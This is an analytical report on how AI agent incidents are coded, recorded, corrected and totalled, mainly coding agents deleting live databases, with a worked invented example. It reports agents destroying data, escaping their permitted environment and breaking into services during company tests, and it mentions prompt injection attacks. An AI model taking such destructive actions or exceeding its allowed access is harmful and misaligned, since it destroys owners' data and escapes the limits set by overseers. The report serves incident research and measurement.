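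Finally, coders need an "unknown" option so that they don't have to guess. For *Getting the whole story*, two researchers coded 108 patient reports of unsafe care. They marked reports with too little information about harm as "n/a" and tested agreement on the remaining 101, which gave a weighted kappa of 0.63. Jiao and colleagues likewise left 112 of their 1,331 incidents (8.4%) without a category for harm to the individual child.

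Kappa can depend heavily on how researchers count "unknown". Suppose the reports on six of the 16 incidents that Ana and Ben both called negligible contained nothing about losses, and both coders would have chosen "unknown" if they could. If "unknown" counts as a fourth label, kappa rises from 0.34 to 0.74. If those six incidents are excluded, it falls to 0.31. The coders agree on which reports lack information, but they agree no better than before on severity. Researchers should therefore publish one figure for agreement on whether an incident can be rated and another for agreement on the ratings.

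### When both coders are wrong

Agreement statistics compare coders' ratings with one another, not with what happened. If Ana and Ben had both rated the PocketOS incident from Crane's long post, they would have agreed that three months of bookings were lost, but Railway recovered them within days. Two coders who read the first story about *The Challenge Sverige* would also have agreed that an agent deleted the season.

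A second coder working from the same report can catch a misreading of it but not a factual error in it. The two reviewers in MIT's pilot could use only the reports in the AI Incident Database and had to ignore anything else they knew, so an error in a report would have misled both. In ROGUE-AI, the two labelling models read a summary of each report, so any mistake in the summary would have reached both. Wang and colleagues reduced this risk by first checking the records against more detailed sources.

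Coders can also share a misunderstanding of the scale. Wunder and colleagues asked their 196 participants what the CVSS question about "availability" covers. Of these, 74 chose the correct answer, the performance and operation of the affected component, while 112 thought it also covered the component's data. Two participants picked at random would therefore be more than twice as likely to agree on that wrong answer as on the right one.

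Researchers could measure how much the source affects ratings by giving one coder the earliest story about each incident and the other the post-mortem, then swapping the roles for half of the incidents. For a separate set of incidents, both coders would read the same document, which would show how much they disagree when the source is the same. Any further disagreement in the first set would come from the difference in sources.

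## How should a record be kept so that it can be corrected?

In late November 2026, the OECD incident monitor's entries on the deletions at PocketOS, DataTalks.Club and Replit still described the data as lost, although the owners had recovered it within days. Anyone who rates or counts incidents from such entries repeats the error. Editors need to store each fact with a source and a date, so that they can correct it later without hiding what people believed before.

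### Three entries about data that came back

OECD's PocketOS entry still lists "significant data loss". OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* states that Grigorev "lost 2.5 years of data", and the explanation in its *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) refers to "permanent data loss". None of the three pages mentions a recovery or shows a history of changes.

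The PocketOS entry dates from the day Crane announced the recovery, so its summary may have matched the news when the language model wrote it. The DataTalks.Club entry was probably wrong from the start. AWS had restored everything before Grigorev published *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, which includes the time of the restoration. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots* put the loss in the headline ("nuked in an instant") and the recovery in the line below ("a happy ending of sorts"). A model that gave most weight to headlines could easily have missed the recovery.

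The monitor's method makes such errors hard to remove. According to the OECD, a program runs every day and collects news articles about events from the previous one to four days. The program can add articles to an entry for four days, but the machine-written summary does not change after the first day. After the four days, the program is likely to treat a new article as a separate event. TV4's denial that an agent had deleted its show appeared in the press on the fifth day after the first story, too late for this window. A founder's own post-mortem would not be included, because the monitor collects only news articles.

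The OECD has a good reason to automate the work, because the monitor adds roughly 10 to 30 incidents and hazards a day. Automation also makes it easy to rewrite a summary. The OECD is already re-annotating incidents from before November 2024 with its newer method. It could do the same for every entry after 30 days, but the program would first need to be able to match late articles to old events.

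Human editors did better on two of these cases. In the AI Incident Database, *Incident 1469* covers the PocketOS deletion and mentions that Railway helped recover the data. *Incident 1424* covers DataTalks.Club and mentions that AWS "reportedly later restored a snapshot". Both pages also link to earlier versions of the record.

Even these records are hard to check. The PocketOS record lists three news stories, all with headlines about the deletion, so it is unclear which one supports the statement about recovery. One of the three, reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *Report 7311* (2026), dates the deletion to "Friday, April 25, 2026", but 25 April was a Saturday. The record gives the correct date, 24 April, but has no note about the conflict, so a later editor who trusts the news story might change the date to 25 April.

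### What to store with each fact

A record first needs a permanent identifier, so that citations to it still lead to the same incident after the title or the facts change. Kumar and colleagues never reassign a number in the Agent Incident Registry. When two of their records turned out not to involve AI, they kept both and labelled them as not involving AI. The same approach would suit the Swedish television case, because if an editor deleted the record, people looking for the case would find only the early stories that blamed an agent.

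Each fact also needs a source and a word-for-word quotation from it. Kumar and colleagues require at least one of each before they admit a record, and had set aside 52 leads that had no retrievable source. A later editor can use the quotation to tell whether the source was wrong or someone copied it incorrectly. If Wang and colleagues had stored quotations, they could have counted how many of their 76 corrections fixed errors made by the press.

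When a fact is missing, the record should also include the reason, because a blank field does not show whether an editor could still find it. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024), which draws on seven years of editing and more than 750 incidents, distinguishes information that is *unavailable* to an editor from information that is *unattainable*. A repair bill that a company has not published is unavailable, but an editor can ask for it. If someone has destroyed the only log of a session, the commands in it may be unattainable.

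Confidence labels show how far to trust what a record contains. Kumar and colleagues rate 457 of their records as high-confidence and 30 as medium, mostly according to whether they found the original source or only a secondary report. One label for a whole record is too coarse for estimating harm. For example, Railway is an excellent source on whether it restored a database, but a poor one on what the rental firms lost that weekend.

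Paeth and colleagues describe a finer system that some AI Incident Database annotators use to classify technical causes. An annotator marks each cause as "known" or "potential" and stores the supporting text and a reason for the choice. Other editors can then change the label as evidence arrives. The same labels would work for the extent of the harm. After the Prisma deletion, for example, an annotator could have marked "the agent emptied all 22 tables" as known and "the reviews are gone for good" as potential.

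The cause of a loss often stays uncertain, but Paeth and colleagues don't regard this as a reason to leave incidents out. An editor can record as known that an agent sent the delete command, and as potential that an engineer with the same access would not have sent it.

Finally, people need a way to request a correction. Kumar and colleagues work for a company that sells security products for agents, and they plan a correction process that is independent of their employer. The process was not yet running when they closed the collection on 5 September 2026. Until it is, a company that disputes its record has to appeal to Kumar and colleagues, whose employer may be selling to that company's competitors.

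### Two dates for each fact

A correctable record has two dates for every fact, when the fact was true and when people learned it. Database designers call these *valid time* and *transaction time*. A typical record has only the date of the event.

AWS made its backup of the DataTalks.Club database at about 2 a.m. on 26 February, but Grigorev did not learn until about 12:30 a.m. on the 27th that a copy had survived. With both times recorded, a researcher can work out that a copy existed at midnight and that Grigorev had no way to know it. The researcher can then judge Grigorev's decisions that night fairly and still estimate the loss correctly.

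The two dates also let an editor distinguish harm that was reversed from harm that never happened. For PocketOS, the editor would keep the fact "bookings missing", with a start date of 24 April, and add an end date once Railway had restored them. For Reuters' mistaken report about Modal, the editor would mark the claim as withdrawn on 29 July and record no period when it was true. If the editor overwrote both statements instead, the records would look the same.

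Different harms from one incident can end on different days, so one end date for the whole incident is not enough. Paeth and colleagues discuss an extreme case in which Dutch authorities wrongly accused families of benefits fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Nobody can say exactly when the algorithm began to influence decisions, and the harm to families whose children went into foster care has no clear end. Agent incidents are usually simpler, but staff may still be repairing customer accounts long after a website is back online.

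### One incident or several?

A widely reported deletion can produce dozens of articles, and each could become a separate record. Kumar and colleagues started with 602 candidates from 17 kinds of source. To find duplicates, they looked for shared identifiers, sources or quotations, matching companies and dates, and similar titles. One of them reviewed every proposed match. Merging 115 duplicates left 487 records, so counting every candidate would have overstated the total by 24%.

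They also published which candidates went into which record, so someone who finds a wrong merger can undo it. This would be impossible if the originals were gone.

Merging also requires rules about what counts as one event. The registry combines several reports of the same event into one record, and it also gives a campaign of attacks a single record, however many victims there are. A software flaw and a later attack that exploits it get separate records only if the attack has its own source and raises a separate question about actual harm. Under these rules, the July break-ins by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face and on four other services would probably be one record. Because the number of records doesn't show the number of victims, the editor should list each victim inside the record, with a separate loss for each.

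When one product fails many people in the same way, the AI Incident Database groups the cases as *variants*, which Paeth and colleagues define as incidents with the same causes, similar harms and the same AI systems as a known incident. If ten developers lost databases because an agent gave Prisma the wrong address, an editor could list nine as variants of the first. This saves work, but each variant still needs a record of its own loss, or any total will omit nine losses.

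### What the reporting forms ask for

Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, set out a form with 29 questions that countries could share. They collected 88 candidate questions from four existing systems, including the AI Incident Database and a portal for product recalls. They kept the ten that appeared in at least three of the systems and added 19 others. Only seven are compulsory:

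- title;
- description;
- how the AI system relates to the incident;
- who is submitting the report;
- supporting material;
- severity;
- type of harm.

A short list of compulsory questions encourages people to report, and countries may make more questions compulsory. But a report can meet the minimum without a date, the name of the AI system or the amount of the loss. The form requires a severity level but not the figures that would justify it.

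*Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) proposes 30 fields for AI incident databases. Agarwal and Nene compared the AI Incident Database with AIAAC, another public collection, and found that neither had fields for severity, cause or the version of the AI application, so they added all three. The version matters for coding agents because a fault may disappear with the next model.

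| Information | OECD framework | 30-field proposal | Agent Incident Registry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part played by AI | Required | Included under cause | Required |
| Severity | Required | Included | Realized harm: yes or no |
| Amount lost | Optional | No separate field | Field too often empty to use |
| Whether the harm can be undone | No field | No field | Field too often empty to use |
| Evidence | Supporting material required | Link to a description or article | Link and quotation required |
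| Confidence | No field | No field | High or medium, for the whole record |

Neither the OECD form nor the 30-field proposal has a question that directly covers whether the harm can be undone, the fact that changed most in the database deletions. Someone filling in the OECD form could mention a recovery under "actions taken", where remediation is one of the choices. Adding the question "Has anyone recovered the data?", with the answers *all*, *part*, *none* and *not yet known*, would fix the omission.

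A shared form would also make it easier to combine reports from different people. In *AI Incidents*, Dixon and Frase (2025) propose standard components for mandatory reports and recommend that voluntary and public reports draw on the same set. If an agent deleted someone's data, that person and the agent's developer could then describe the deletion in terms that an editor could match.

### What public sources leave out

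Adding a field to a record does not mean that sources will contain the information to fill it. Kumar and colleagues had fields for reversibility, financial loss and the agent's authority, but left all three out of their analysis because so few sources covered them. The field for the agent's level of tool access is "unknown" in all 487 records.

For 390 of the records (80%), the sources do not cover how safeguards performed, such as whether an approval prompt appeared or a permission check failed. Kumar and colleagues enter "unknown" in these cases rather than assume there was no safeguard, which would imply that four in five incidents happened without one. The other 97 records can't show how often safeguards work either, because the news rarely covers incidents that a safeguard prevented.

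Much of the missing information exists in companies' logs. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, list what an investigator needs, under three headings:

- **Activity logs:** the user's and developer's instructions, outside text the agent read, its written reasoning, its actions and the time of each.
- **System documentation and access:** the exact version of the model and the agent, recent changes to them, and access to the same version for a rerun.
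- **Tool information:** what each tool allowed, how the agent got access, what errors came back, and the state of the tool before, during and after the agent used it.

Recording the number of rows in each table before and after a command would settle many arguments about deleted data, because nobody would need to rely on the agent's count or the owner's memory.

The agent's written reasoning is useful but less reliable because, as Ezell and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't always match the process that produced the action. Anthropic had to withdraw an explanation based on such reasoning.

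Companies can't publish all of this, since prompts may contain passwords or customers' details. Ezell and colleagues therefore propose that the incident report include the versions, a description of the tools and an edited log, while the developer keeps the full logs for investigators who ask for them.

A record can be corrected against the logs only if they still exist. In 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years when it detected a policy violation. Some approved customers had agreements under which it stored nothing. Some of the revisions described earlier came after more than 30 days. METR and Redwood Research published their count of attacking agents 44 days after Hugging Face cut off the intrusion, and Anthropic found a January break-in in August. Both investigations concerned companies' own tests, for which the transcripts survived. Ezell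 and colleagues recommend extending the default period when an incident needs investigation, so the first report should also trigger an order to keep the logs.

### Reports in stages

Several laws already allow for an incomplete first account by letting companies report in stages. The table gives the main deadlines in five sets of rules.

| Rules | First report | Later reports | Position in December 2026 |
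|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | 15 days after learning of a serious incident; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | A complete report, if the first was incomplete | Duties for high-risk systems postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm; 5 for a serious security breach | Every four weeks until resolved; a final report within 60 days of that | Voluntary; in use since August 2025 |
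| DORA | 4 hours after rating an incident as major, normally within 24 hours of learning of it | Intermediate report within 72 hours of the first; final report within a month of the latest intermediate one | In force since January 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | The company may amend its report | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | No fixed stages | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

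Article 73, which covers only high-risk systems, was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment entered into force on 27 July. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), high-risk duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws. The amendment may not have changed the date of Article 73, but the article has little practical effect until the rules on high-risk systems apply.

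The amendment also changes who receives some reports. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the EU's AI Office will supervise systems whose provider also supplies the general-purpose model they run on, and will receive serious incident reports about them. If a coding agent ever counted as high-risk, a report about Claude Code would go to the AI Office, while one about Cursor running Anthropic's model would probably go to a national authority.

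The AI Act has required developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents since August 2025, and the code of practice gives those that sign it a timetable for doing so. The two American laws also cover developers of the most capable models, but only for incidents far more serious than a deleted database.

DORA is the most relevant of the five to coding agents, even though it is not an AI law, because a bank must report a major computer failure whether an agent, an engineer or a power cut caused it. Its reporting stages are also the best model for a public database. The bank files an intermediate report even if nothing has changed, so a regulator can tell a stable figure from one that nobody has checked. If the incident turns out never to have been major, the bank files a reclassification and the original notice stays on file.

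Reporting in stages helps only if the form lets companies answer "not yet known." Otherwise they may file placeholders, as Change Healthcare did when it reported 500 people affected.

Penalties are another obstacle to correcting records. Wei and Heim note that few reporting systems work well for both learning and punishment, because a company that fears a fine has reason to disclose as little as possible. A vague first report is hard to correct because it contains few definite claims. Regulators could reduce the problem by punishing late or missing reports but not corrections made in good faith.

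Most of these legal reports are confidential, so later filings can correct the public record only if the company or the regulator releases them.

### A sample record

The following incident is invented. Larkspur, a three-person company, makes booking software for 40 dental clinics. At 3 p.m. on Monday 3 August 2026, its coding agent deletes live data while tidying up a test database. An editor writes the first version of the record that evening and revises it on days 7 and 60.

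| Fact | Day 1 (3 August) | Day 7 (9 August) | Day 60 (1 October) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier | 2026-0412, version 1 | 2026-0412, version 2 | 2026-0412, version 3 |
| What the agent deleted | The whole database. *Founder's post; low confidence* | Only the bookings table. *Host's log; high confidence* | No change |
| Cause | The agent. *Founder's post; low confidence* | The agent sent the command. *Session log; high confidence* | Also, its key allowed deletion and approval was off. *Post-mortem; medium confidence* |
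| Data recovered | Not yet known | All but 240 bookings. *Host and founder; high confidence* | 212 of the 240 re-entered; 28 lost for good. *Post-mortem; medium confidence* |
| Time offline | Still offline | 31 hours. *Host's log; high confidence* | No change |
| Gross loss to Larkspur | $1.5 million. *Founder's guess; low confidence* | $8,000–$40,000. *Editor's estimate; medium confidence* | $14,000. *Invoices and time sheets; high confidence* |
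| Money recovered | Not yet known | Insurance claim open | $5,000. *Insurer's letter; high confidence* |
| Clinics' own losses | Not yet known | Not yet known | At least $4,000 at 9 clinics; 31 did not reply. *Editor's survey; medium confidence* |
| Severity (MIT FutureTech's financial scale) | 3, provisional | 1 or 2, provisional; replaces 3 | 2; replaces "1 or 2" |

A full record would add a quotation to each fact, along with the dates when it happened and when the editor learned of it. For instance, the 28 bookings were lost from 3 p.m. on 3 August, but the editor learned of the permanent loss only on 1 October. The record gives the number of bookings and leaves their value blank.

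The gross loss of $14,000 consists of 120 hours of staff time at $75 an hour, $3,500 in compensation to clinics and $1,500 for emergency support. This puts the incident at level 2, which starts at $10,000. The net loss after the insurer's payment is $9,000, which would be level 1. The editor therefore has to note that the rating uses the gross loss, or the next editor may mistake it for an error and change it to 1 without any new evidence.

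The editor should keep the founder's guess of $1.5 million even though it was about a hundred times too high. Researchers need pairs of early and final figures to test first reports for bias, and this guess and the final $14,000 are one such pair. If a clinic sues Larkspur the following spring, the editor can add the legal costs in version 4 and leave the first three versions as they are.

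## What can collected incidents say about total harm?

If every incident had a record as complete as Larkspur's, an analyst could add up the losses, but the total would cover only the incidents that editors had found, which could account for most of the harm from coding agents or a small part of it. The total also wouldn't show how risky the agents are without a count of how often they ran, since 100 deletions would be alarming in 10,000 runs but reassuring in 10 billion.

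### Counts without a denominator

An incident rate is the number of incidents divided by a *denominator*, the number of agent runs, users or deployments in which an incident could have happened. The Agent Incident Registry has no denominator, so Kumar and colleagues warn readers not to use it to estimate how often agents fail or which vendor is riskiest. They add that NASA gives a similar warning about its voluntary aviation safety reports, which cannot establish how often an event happens or whether it is becoming more common.

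Publicity also affects which incidents a collection contains. A vendor with a well-run disclosure programme appears more often than one that discloses nothing. Kumar and colleagues searched in English, so they may have missed incidents reported only in other languages.

Surveys of companies do have a denominator. Two thirds of organisations in a Cloud Security Alliance survey had a cybersecurity incident related to AI agents within a year, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Unchecked AI Agents Cause Cybersecurity Incidents at Two Thirds of Firms*. The Paypers reports that the company Token Security commissioned the survey, which 418 IT and security professionals answered online in January 2026. It also reports that 35% of those with incidents reported financial losses. That is roughly 23% of all respondents.

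This figure is still not a failure rate for agents, because a company with ten agents counts the same as one with ten thousand. People whose employer has had an incident may also be more willing to answer. None of those who reported an incident said it had no material impact on the business, so they may have left out harmless incidents.

### What lies behind the registry's 24%

Of the registry's 336 core records, those in which a generative AI system acted, 24% involved realized harm. That share depends mostly on how the events became public, so it is not a reliable estimate of how often agent incidents cause harm.

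| How the event became public | Core records with realized harm | All records with realized harm |
|---|---|---|
| In the wild: someone observed a real attack or attempt | 44 of 56 (79%) | 92 of 110 (84%) |
| Safety failure: harm or a near miss without an attacker | 34 of 38 (89%) | 87 of 92 (95%) |
| Responsible disclosure: someone reported a flaw in a product | 2 of 164 (1%) | 2 of 199 (1%) |
| Research demonstration | 1 of 78 (1%) | 3 of 86 (3%) |
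| Total | 81 of 336 (24%) | 184 of 487 (38%) |

Disclosed flaws and demonstrations make up 72% of the core records and almost never involve a victim. If researchers had published half as many of them, the share of all core records that involve a victim would have been about 37%, even though no more people had been harmed.

Realized harm occurred in 24% of the core records. The security-research website embracethered.com supplied 75 of those records, none of which involved realized harm, and excluding them raises the share to 31%. Excluding the ten largest sources raises it to 40%, or 67 of 166 records. No particular mix of sources is the right one, so neither 24% nor 40% is the "true" share.

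The usual margin of error does not reflect this problem. It treats the 336 records as independent, which gives a 95% interval of 20% to 29%. When Kumar and colleagues resampled whole websites instead of single records, they got a wider interval of 15% to 38%. Even that interval covers only variation among the sources they found.

The same effect can create a false pattern. Realized harm appears in 8% of core records about assistants, which do little on their own, and in 54% of those about fully autonomous systems. But the two groups also contain different kinds of records. Disclosed flaws and demonstrations make up 76 of the 83 records about assistants, compared with 26 of the 59 about fully autonomous systems. When Kumar and colleagues recalculated the shares for the whole registry as if every level of autonomy had the same mix of disclosure types, they got 42% for assistants, 41% for systems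 that ask for approval, 34% for semi-autonomous systems and 45% for fully autonomous ones. Autonomy may still be dangerous, but the registry isn't enough to establish that.

### What people report losing

Wang and colleagues sorted the 199 incidents in the ROGUE-AI collection that were eligible for replication by type of evidence. In 72, the harm happened outside a test. Another 89 were attacks that researchers demonstrated on products already on sale, 28 came from companies' evaluations of models, and 10 came from reports on attack campaigns.

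Of the 72 incidents in the wild, 62 had no attacker. Only two involved prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent will read. Among the 89 demonstrations, 88 had an attacker and 76 used prompt injection. Data loss was the most common harm in the wild (32 incidents), followed by data disclosure and agents escaping their permitted environment (ten each).

These figures are good evidence that agents destroy data without anyone attacking them. They are weaker evidence that attacks are rare, because an owner soon notices an empty database but may never discover that someone has copied it. A thief also has good reason to keep the copying secret. Some of the gap between 32 losses and ten disclosures could therefore exist because victims notice losses more easily.

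### Did agents become more dangerous in 2026?

Wang and colleagues found 13 eligible incidents without an attacker in 2025 and 77 in the first ten months of 2026, an increase from about 1.1 a month to 7.7. Incidents with an attacker rose much less, from 50 to 59, or from about 4.2 a month to 5.9.

Three quantities determine how many incidents the public hears about:

public incidents = agent runs × harmful incidents per run × share of incidents that become public

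If people ran agents 3.5 times as often and victims were twice as likely to post about a loss, the number of reported incidents would rise sevenfold with no change in the risk per run. If people instead ran agents seven times as often and reporting still doubled, the same sevenfold rise would mean the risk per run had halved.

Reporting appears to have grown. By subtraction, about 27 of the 90 incidents without an attacker came from companies' evaluations of models, which outsiders usually learn about only if the company publishes them. Wang and colleagues do not split these by year, but the disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic described earlier began in July 2026. Older incidents are also harder to find if the victims' posts have disappeared, as the post about the 48,000 deleted files has.

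Wang and colleagues ran a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, on 63 of their replications. It caused harm in 12% of sessions with the hazard, compared with 15% to 35% for the five models in the main study. This counts against the idea that newer models are more careless in the same situation. But developers may trust a better model with riskier work, which could raise the harm per run even if it makes fewer mistakes on any given task.

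Growth in use and reporting could therefore explain the whole increase, though nothing published so far proves that it does. An analyst would need the number of agent runs each year, ideally counting only runs with access to production.

### Cyera's 188 cases

A larger list comes from Cyera, a data-security company. In *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, Halamish and Tokarev (2026) started with 7,246 publicly reported records from September 2023 to May 2026. They prompted Claude Opus 4.7 to filter and group the records, then reviewed the results by hand. They report 344 verified cases, including 188 in which an AI system directly harmed an organisation without an outside attacker.

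The article's numbers are inconsistent. It later describes the 188 incidents as cases that involved companies' production environments, which is a different definition. Its three categories of damage contain 59, 22 and 137 incidents, which add up to 218, and elsewhere it counts 18 incidents instead of 22 in the second category.

The contents also raise doubts. Three cases each involve a $47,000 bill from an agent stuck in a loop, so they may all be the same story. Some cases are bug reports that users posted on GitHub, and others concern driverless taxis. The account of PocketOS lists some recent data as permanently lost, although Railway had reported a full recovery a month earlier.

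Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 cases from January to November 2025 and a sharp rise from December, which they link to the spread of coding agents. Their explanation is plausible, but the rise has the same three possible explanations as the rise in ROGUE-AI. The list is useful for finding incidents to investigate, but it would be unwise to quote 188 as a count of harmful events.

Other collectors get very different totals. The security company Adversa AI counted nine cases in fourteen months in which a coding agent destroyed data. Wang and colleagues recorded 32 incidents of data loss by agents of all kinds, and Halamish and Tokarev recorded 65 of deletion or destroyed code. These counts don't contradict one another, because their periods and definitions differ, but none of them can be used as the total number of deletions.

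### Why a few losses dominate the total

Suppose 100 coding-agent incidents happen in a year. Ninety cost $2,000 each, nine cost $50,000 each, and one costs $5 million. The total is $5.63 million, and the largest incident accounts for 89% of it. The median loss is $2,000, while the average is $56,300.

If an analyst investigates 20 of these incidents at random and scales up, the estimate will always be far from the real total. The sample has an 80% chance of missing the largest incident, in which case the estimate is typically about $640,000, roughly a ninth of the real total. If the sample includes the largest incident, the estimate is about $25.6 million, more than four times too high.

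Statisticians call such a distribution *heavy-tailed*. A common model for it, the Pareto distribution, gives the share of the total, W, that belongs to the largest fraction of cases, P:

W = P^((α − 2)/(α − 1))

Here α, which must be above 2, describes how quickly large values become rare. At α = 2.32, which roughly fits American household wealth, the top 1% hold about 33% of the total, and at α = 2.1 they hold about 66%. A small error in α therefore greatly changes the estimated share, and the only evidence about α for the largest values comes from a few cases.

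### How one answer can become $10 billion

Researchers ran into this problem when they tried to estimate losses from cybercrime. *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) describes a survey of 1,000 people in which one person claims to have lost $50,000. That one unverified answer raises the average loss by $50 a person, which adds $10 billion to the national estimate for a population of 200 million.

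In a 2006 US Federal Trade Commission survey of identity theft, researchers excluded two of about 5,000 answers, one because it was not identity theft and the other because it was inconsistent with the record. Including them would have added $37.3 billion to the estimated total loss, more than tripling it.

Errors of this kind do not cancel out, because a person who lost $500 can understate the loss by at most $500 but can overstate it by any amount. The problem is worse for rare losses. If one person in 1,000 has suffered a certain loss and one in 100 gives a false answer, most of the reported losses could be false, and a larger survey would have the same proportion of false reports.

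People who respond to a survey may also differ from those who don't. In one of Florêncio and Herley's examples, half of the victims respond but only a tenth of other people do, so victims are heavily over-represented.

A large gap between the average and the median suggests that a few answers dominate the average. A 2007 phishing survey by the research firm Gartner found a median loss of $200 and an average of $857. In slides for the same paper, Florêncio and Herley (2016) treat an average more than three times the median as a sign of trouble and advise readers to ignore any survey published without its median.

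### Testing two surveys of company losses

The consultancy EY surveyed 975 senior executives in August and September 2025. EY's *How can responsible AI bridge the gap between investment and impact?* reports that 99% of their companies had lost money from AI-related risks and 64% had lost more than $1 million. The average loss was $4.4 million, and the total across the sample was $4.3 billion.

EY gives no median, so by Florêncio and Herley's rule readers should ignore the average. But the other figures allow a partial check. Since 64% lost more than $1 million, the median is also above $1 million, and the $4.4 million average is less than 4.4 times the median. The ratio would exceed the warning level of three only if the median were below about $1.47 million. One executive would have had to report a loss of more than $2 billion to account for half of the total. The survey probably depends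 less on a few answers than the phishing surveys did.

The survey's main weakness is how broadly it defines a loss. The most common problems were breaking AI regulations (57%), damage to sustainability goals (55%) and biased output (53%), all of which can happen without an agent deleting a file. The amounts are also executives' own estimates, and because 99% reported losses, many of them probably included the ordinary costs of adopting a new technology.

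The average loss of $4.4 million can't be multiplied by the number of smaller companies to estimate their total losses either. All the respondents' organisations had annual revenue above $1 billion, according to Insurance Journal's *Responsible AI Deployment Linked to Better Business Outcomes* (2025).

*The Hidden Cost of Enterprise AI* (2026), a newer American survey from the AI security vendor WitnessAI, asked about incidents more directly. The Harris Poll questioned 300 executives for it in May and June 2026. Among respondents, 86% said their organisation had investigated at least one AI-related incident in the past year, and 21% said the largest cost $1 million or more. Of those with incidents, 43% put the year's total cost at $2 million or more.

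Those answers are hard to reconcile. If 43% of the 86% had yearly totals of at least $2 million, they make up 37% of all respondents, but only 21% of respondents had any single incident that cost $1 million. At least 16% must therefore have reached $2 million through three or more smaller incidents. This is possible in a large company, but we would also expect it if executives were guessing. WitnessAI publishes the losses only in bands, without an average or median, so nobody can calculate a reliable total from them.

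A better survey of agent incidents could question a random sample of companies, then seek out those with the largest known losses and ask them for invoices. Similarly, a US study of household finances added 438 very wealthy households to an ordinary sample of 3,824, because a random sample would have contained too few wealthy ones.

### A better-documented estimate

In September 2025 a cyberattack stopped production at the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) for about five weeks. It was not an AI incident, but the estimate of its cost is more transparent than the surveys. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit, estimated that the attack cost the UK economy £1.9 billion, within a modelled range of £1.6 to £2.1 billion. It counted more than 5,000 affected organisations, according to Computer Weekly, and warned that the cost could still rise.

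Infosecurity Magazine's *JLR Hack UK's Costliest Ever, Hitting Economy with £1.9bn Loss* explains that the Centre uses six measures, including lost business, emergency response, rebuilding computer systems and supply-chain losses, rather than multiplying one person's answer by a population. Retail Systems' *Jaguar Land Rover outage estimated as 'most damaging cyber event'* reports that more than half of the cost fell on JLR itself, which would be at least £950 million.

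Outsiders can compare that part with the company's accounts. JLR (2025) recorded £196 million of cyber-related costs for the quarter that included the shutdown. A further £64 million later brought the total to nearly £260 million, according to evo. That total leaves out the profit on cars that JLR never built, so it understates the loss. JLR's result before tax and exceptional items for the shutdown quarter was a loss of £485 million, compared with a profit of £398 million a year earlier, a fall of £883 million. Adding the £196 million gives about £1.1 billion.

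The check is rough, because US tariffs also hurt JLR that quarter and some of the attack's effects came later. Still, the figures from the accounts and the model are similar in size. EY's respondents provided nothing that an outsider could check this way.

The attack cost about $2.5 billion, as much as roughly 180,000 incidents the size of Larkspur's. If a coding agent ever caused an outage on that scale, that outage would account for most of the year's total, however carefully editors had counted the small deletions.

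### Estimating the incidents nobody found

Ecologists use a method called *capture-recapture* to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them, release them, and later see how many of a second catch carry a mark. The same method can work with two lists of incidents:

estimated total = (n₁ × n₂) / m

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of incidents on the two lists, and m is the number on both. Suppose one list has 60 incidents, the other has 50, and 20 are on both. The second list contains a third of the first list's incidents, so it presumably contains about a third of all incidents. The estimated total is therefore 60 × 50 / 20, or 150. The two lists together have 90 different incidents, which leaves an estimated 60 on neither list.

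The method assumes that both lists cover the same period and kind of event, and that editors recognise when two entries describe the same incident. If they missed half the matches in this example, m would be 10 and the estimate would double to 300. The method also assumes that being on one list does not make an incident more likely to be on the other, and that incidents are roughly equally easy to find.

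Press coverage breaks those last two assumptions. Editors of different databases read the same news, so a famous incident gets onto every list and an obscure one gets onto none. Suppose 1,000 incidents happen, of which 100 are famous. Each list catches 80% of the famous ones and 2% of the others:

| | Famous | Obscure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents that happened | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| On each list | 80 | 18 | 98 |
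| On both lists | 64 | 0.4 | about 64 |

The formula gives 98 × 98 / 64, or about 150, but the real total is 1,000. The lists overlap heavily because both editors found the famous cases, and this overlap makes the lists look much more complete than they are.

Kumar and colleagues merged 115 duplicates while building their registry. They point out that their sources overlap and are not random samples, so the number of duplicates cannot be used to estimate how many events they missed. An estimate from press-based lists is better read as a minimum, provided the editors have matched the entries correctly. A third list helps analysts detect some kinds of dependence between lists, but no number of public lists can account for incidents that companies always keep secret.

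### What insurers and platforms could supply

An insurer knows how many customers it covers, so it can calculate claims and losses per customer. Suppose it covers 20,000 companies that use coding agents, and in one year it receives 60 valid claims that average $40,000. That is three claims per 1,000 companies and $120 of loss per company. One further claim of $5 million would add $250 per company, so the insurer should publish the number of claims in each size band as well as the average.

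Claims data would also have gaps. Customers don't claim for losses smaller than their deductible, so many incidents that took only a weekend to fix would never appear. Insured companies may be more careful than others, or may buy insurance because they take more risks. And an insurer that records an agent's deletion only as "data loss" can't distinguish it from a human mistake.

The companies that make coding agents could count sessions, and Anthropic has already searched roughly 481 million transcripts for break-ins. A useful denominator would be narrower, such as the number of sessions in which an agent could delete production data or ran a command that deletes something. Cloud hosts could add how often customers asked them to restore data soon afterwards. Investigators could use these requests to find cases to check, though a request does not prove that an agent caused the loss.

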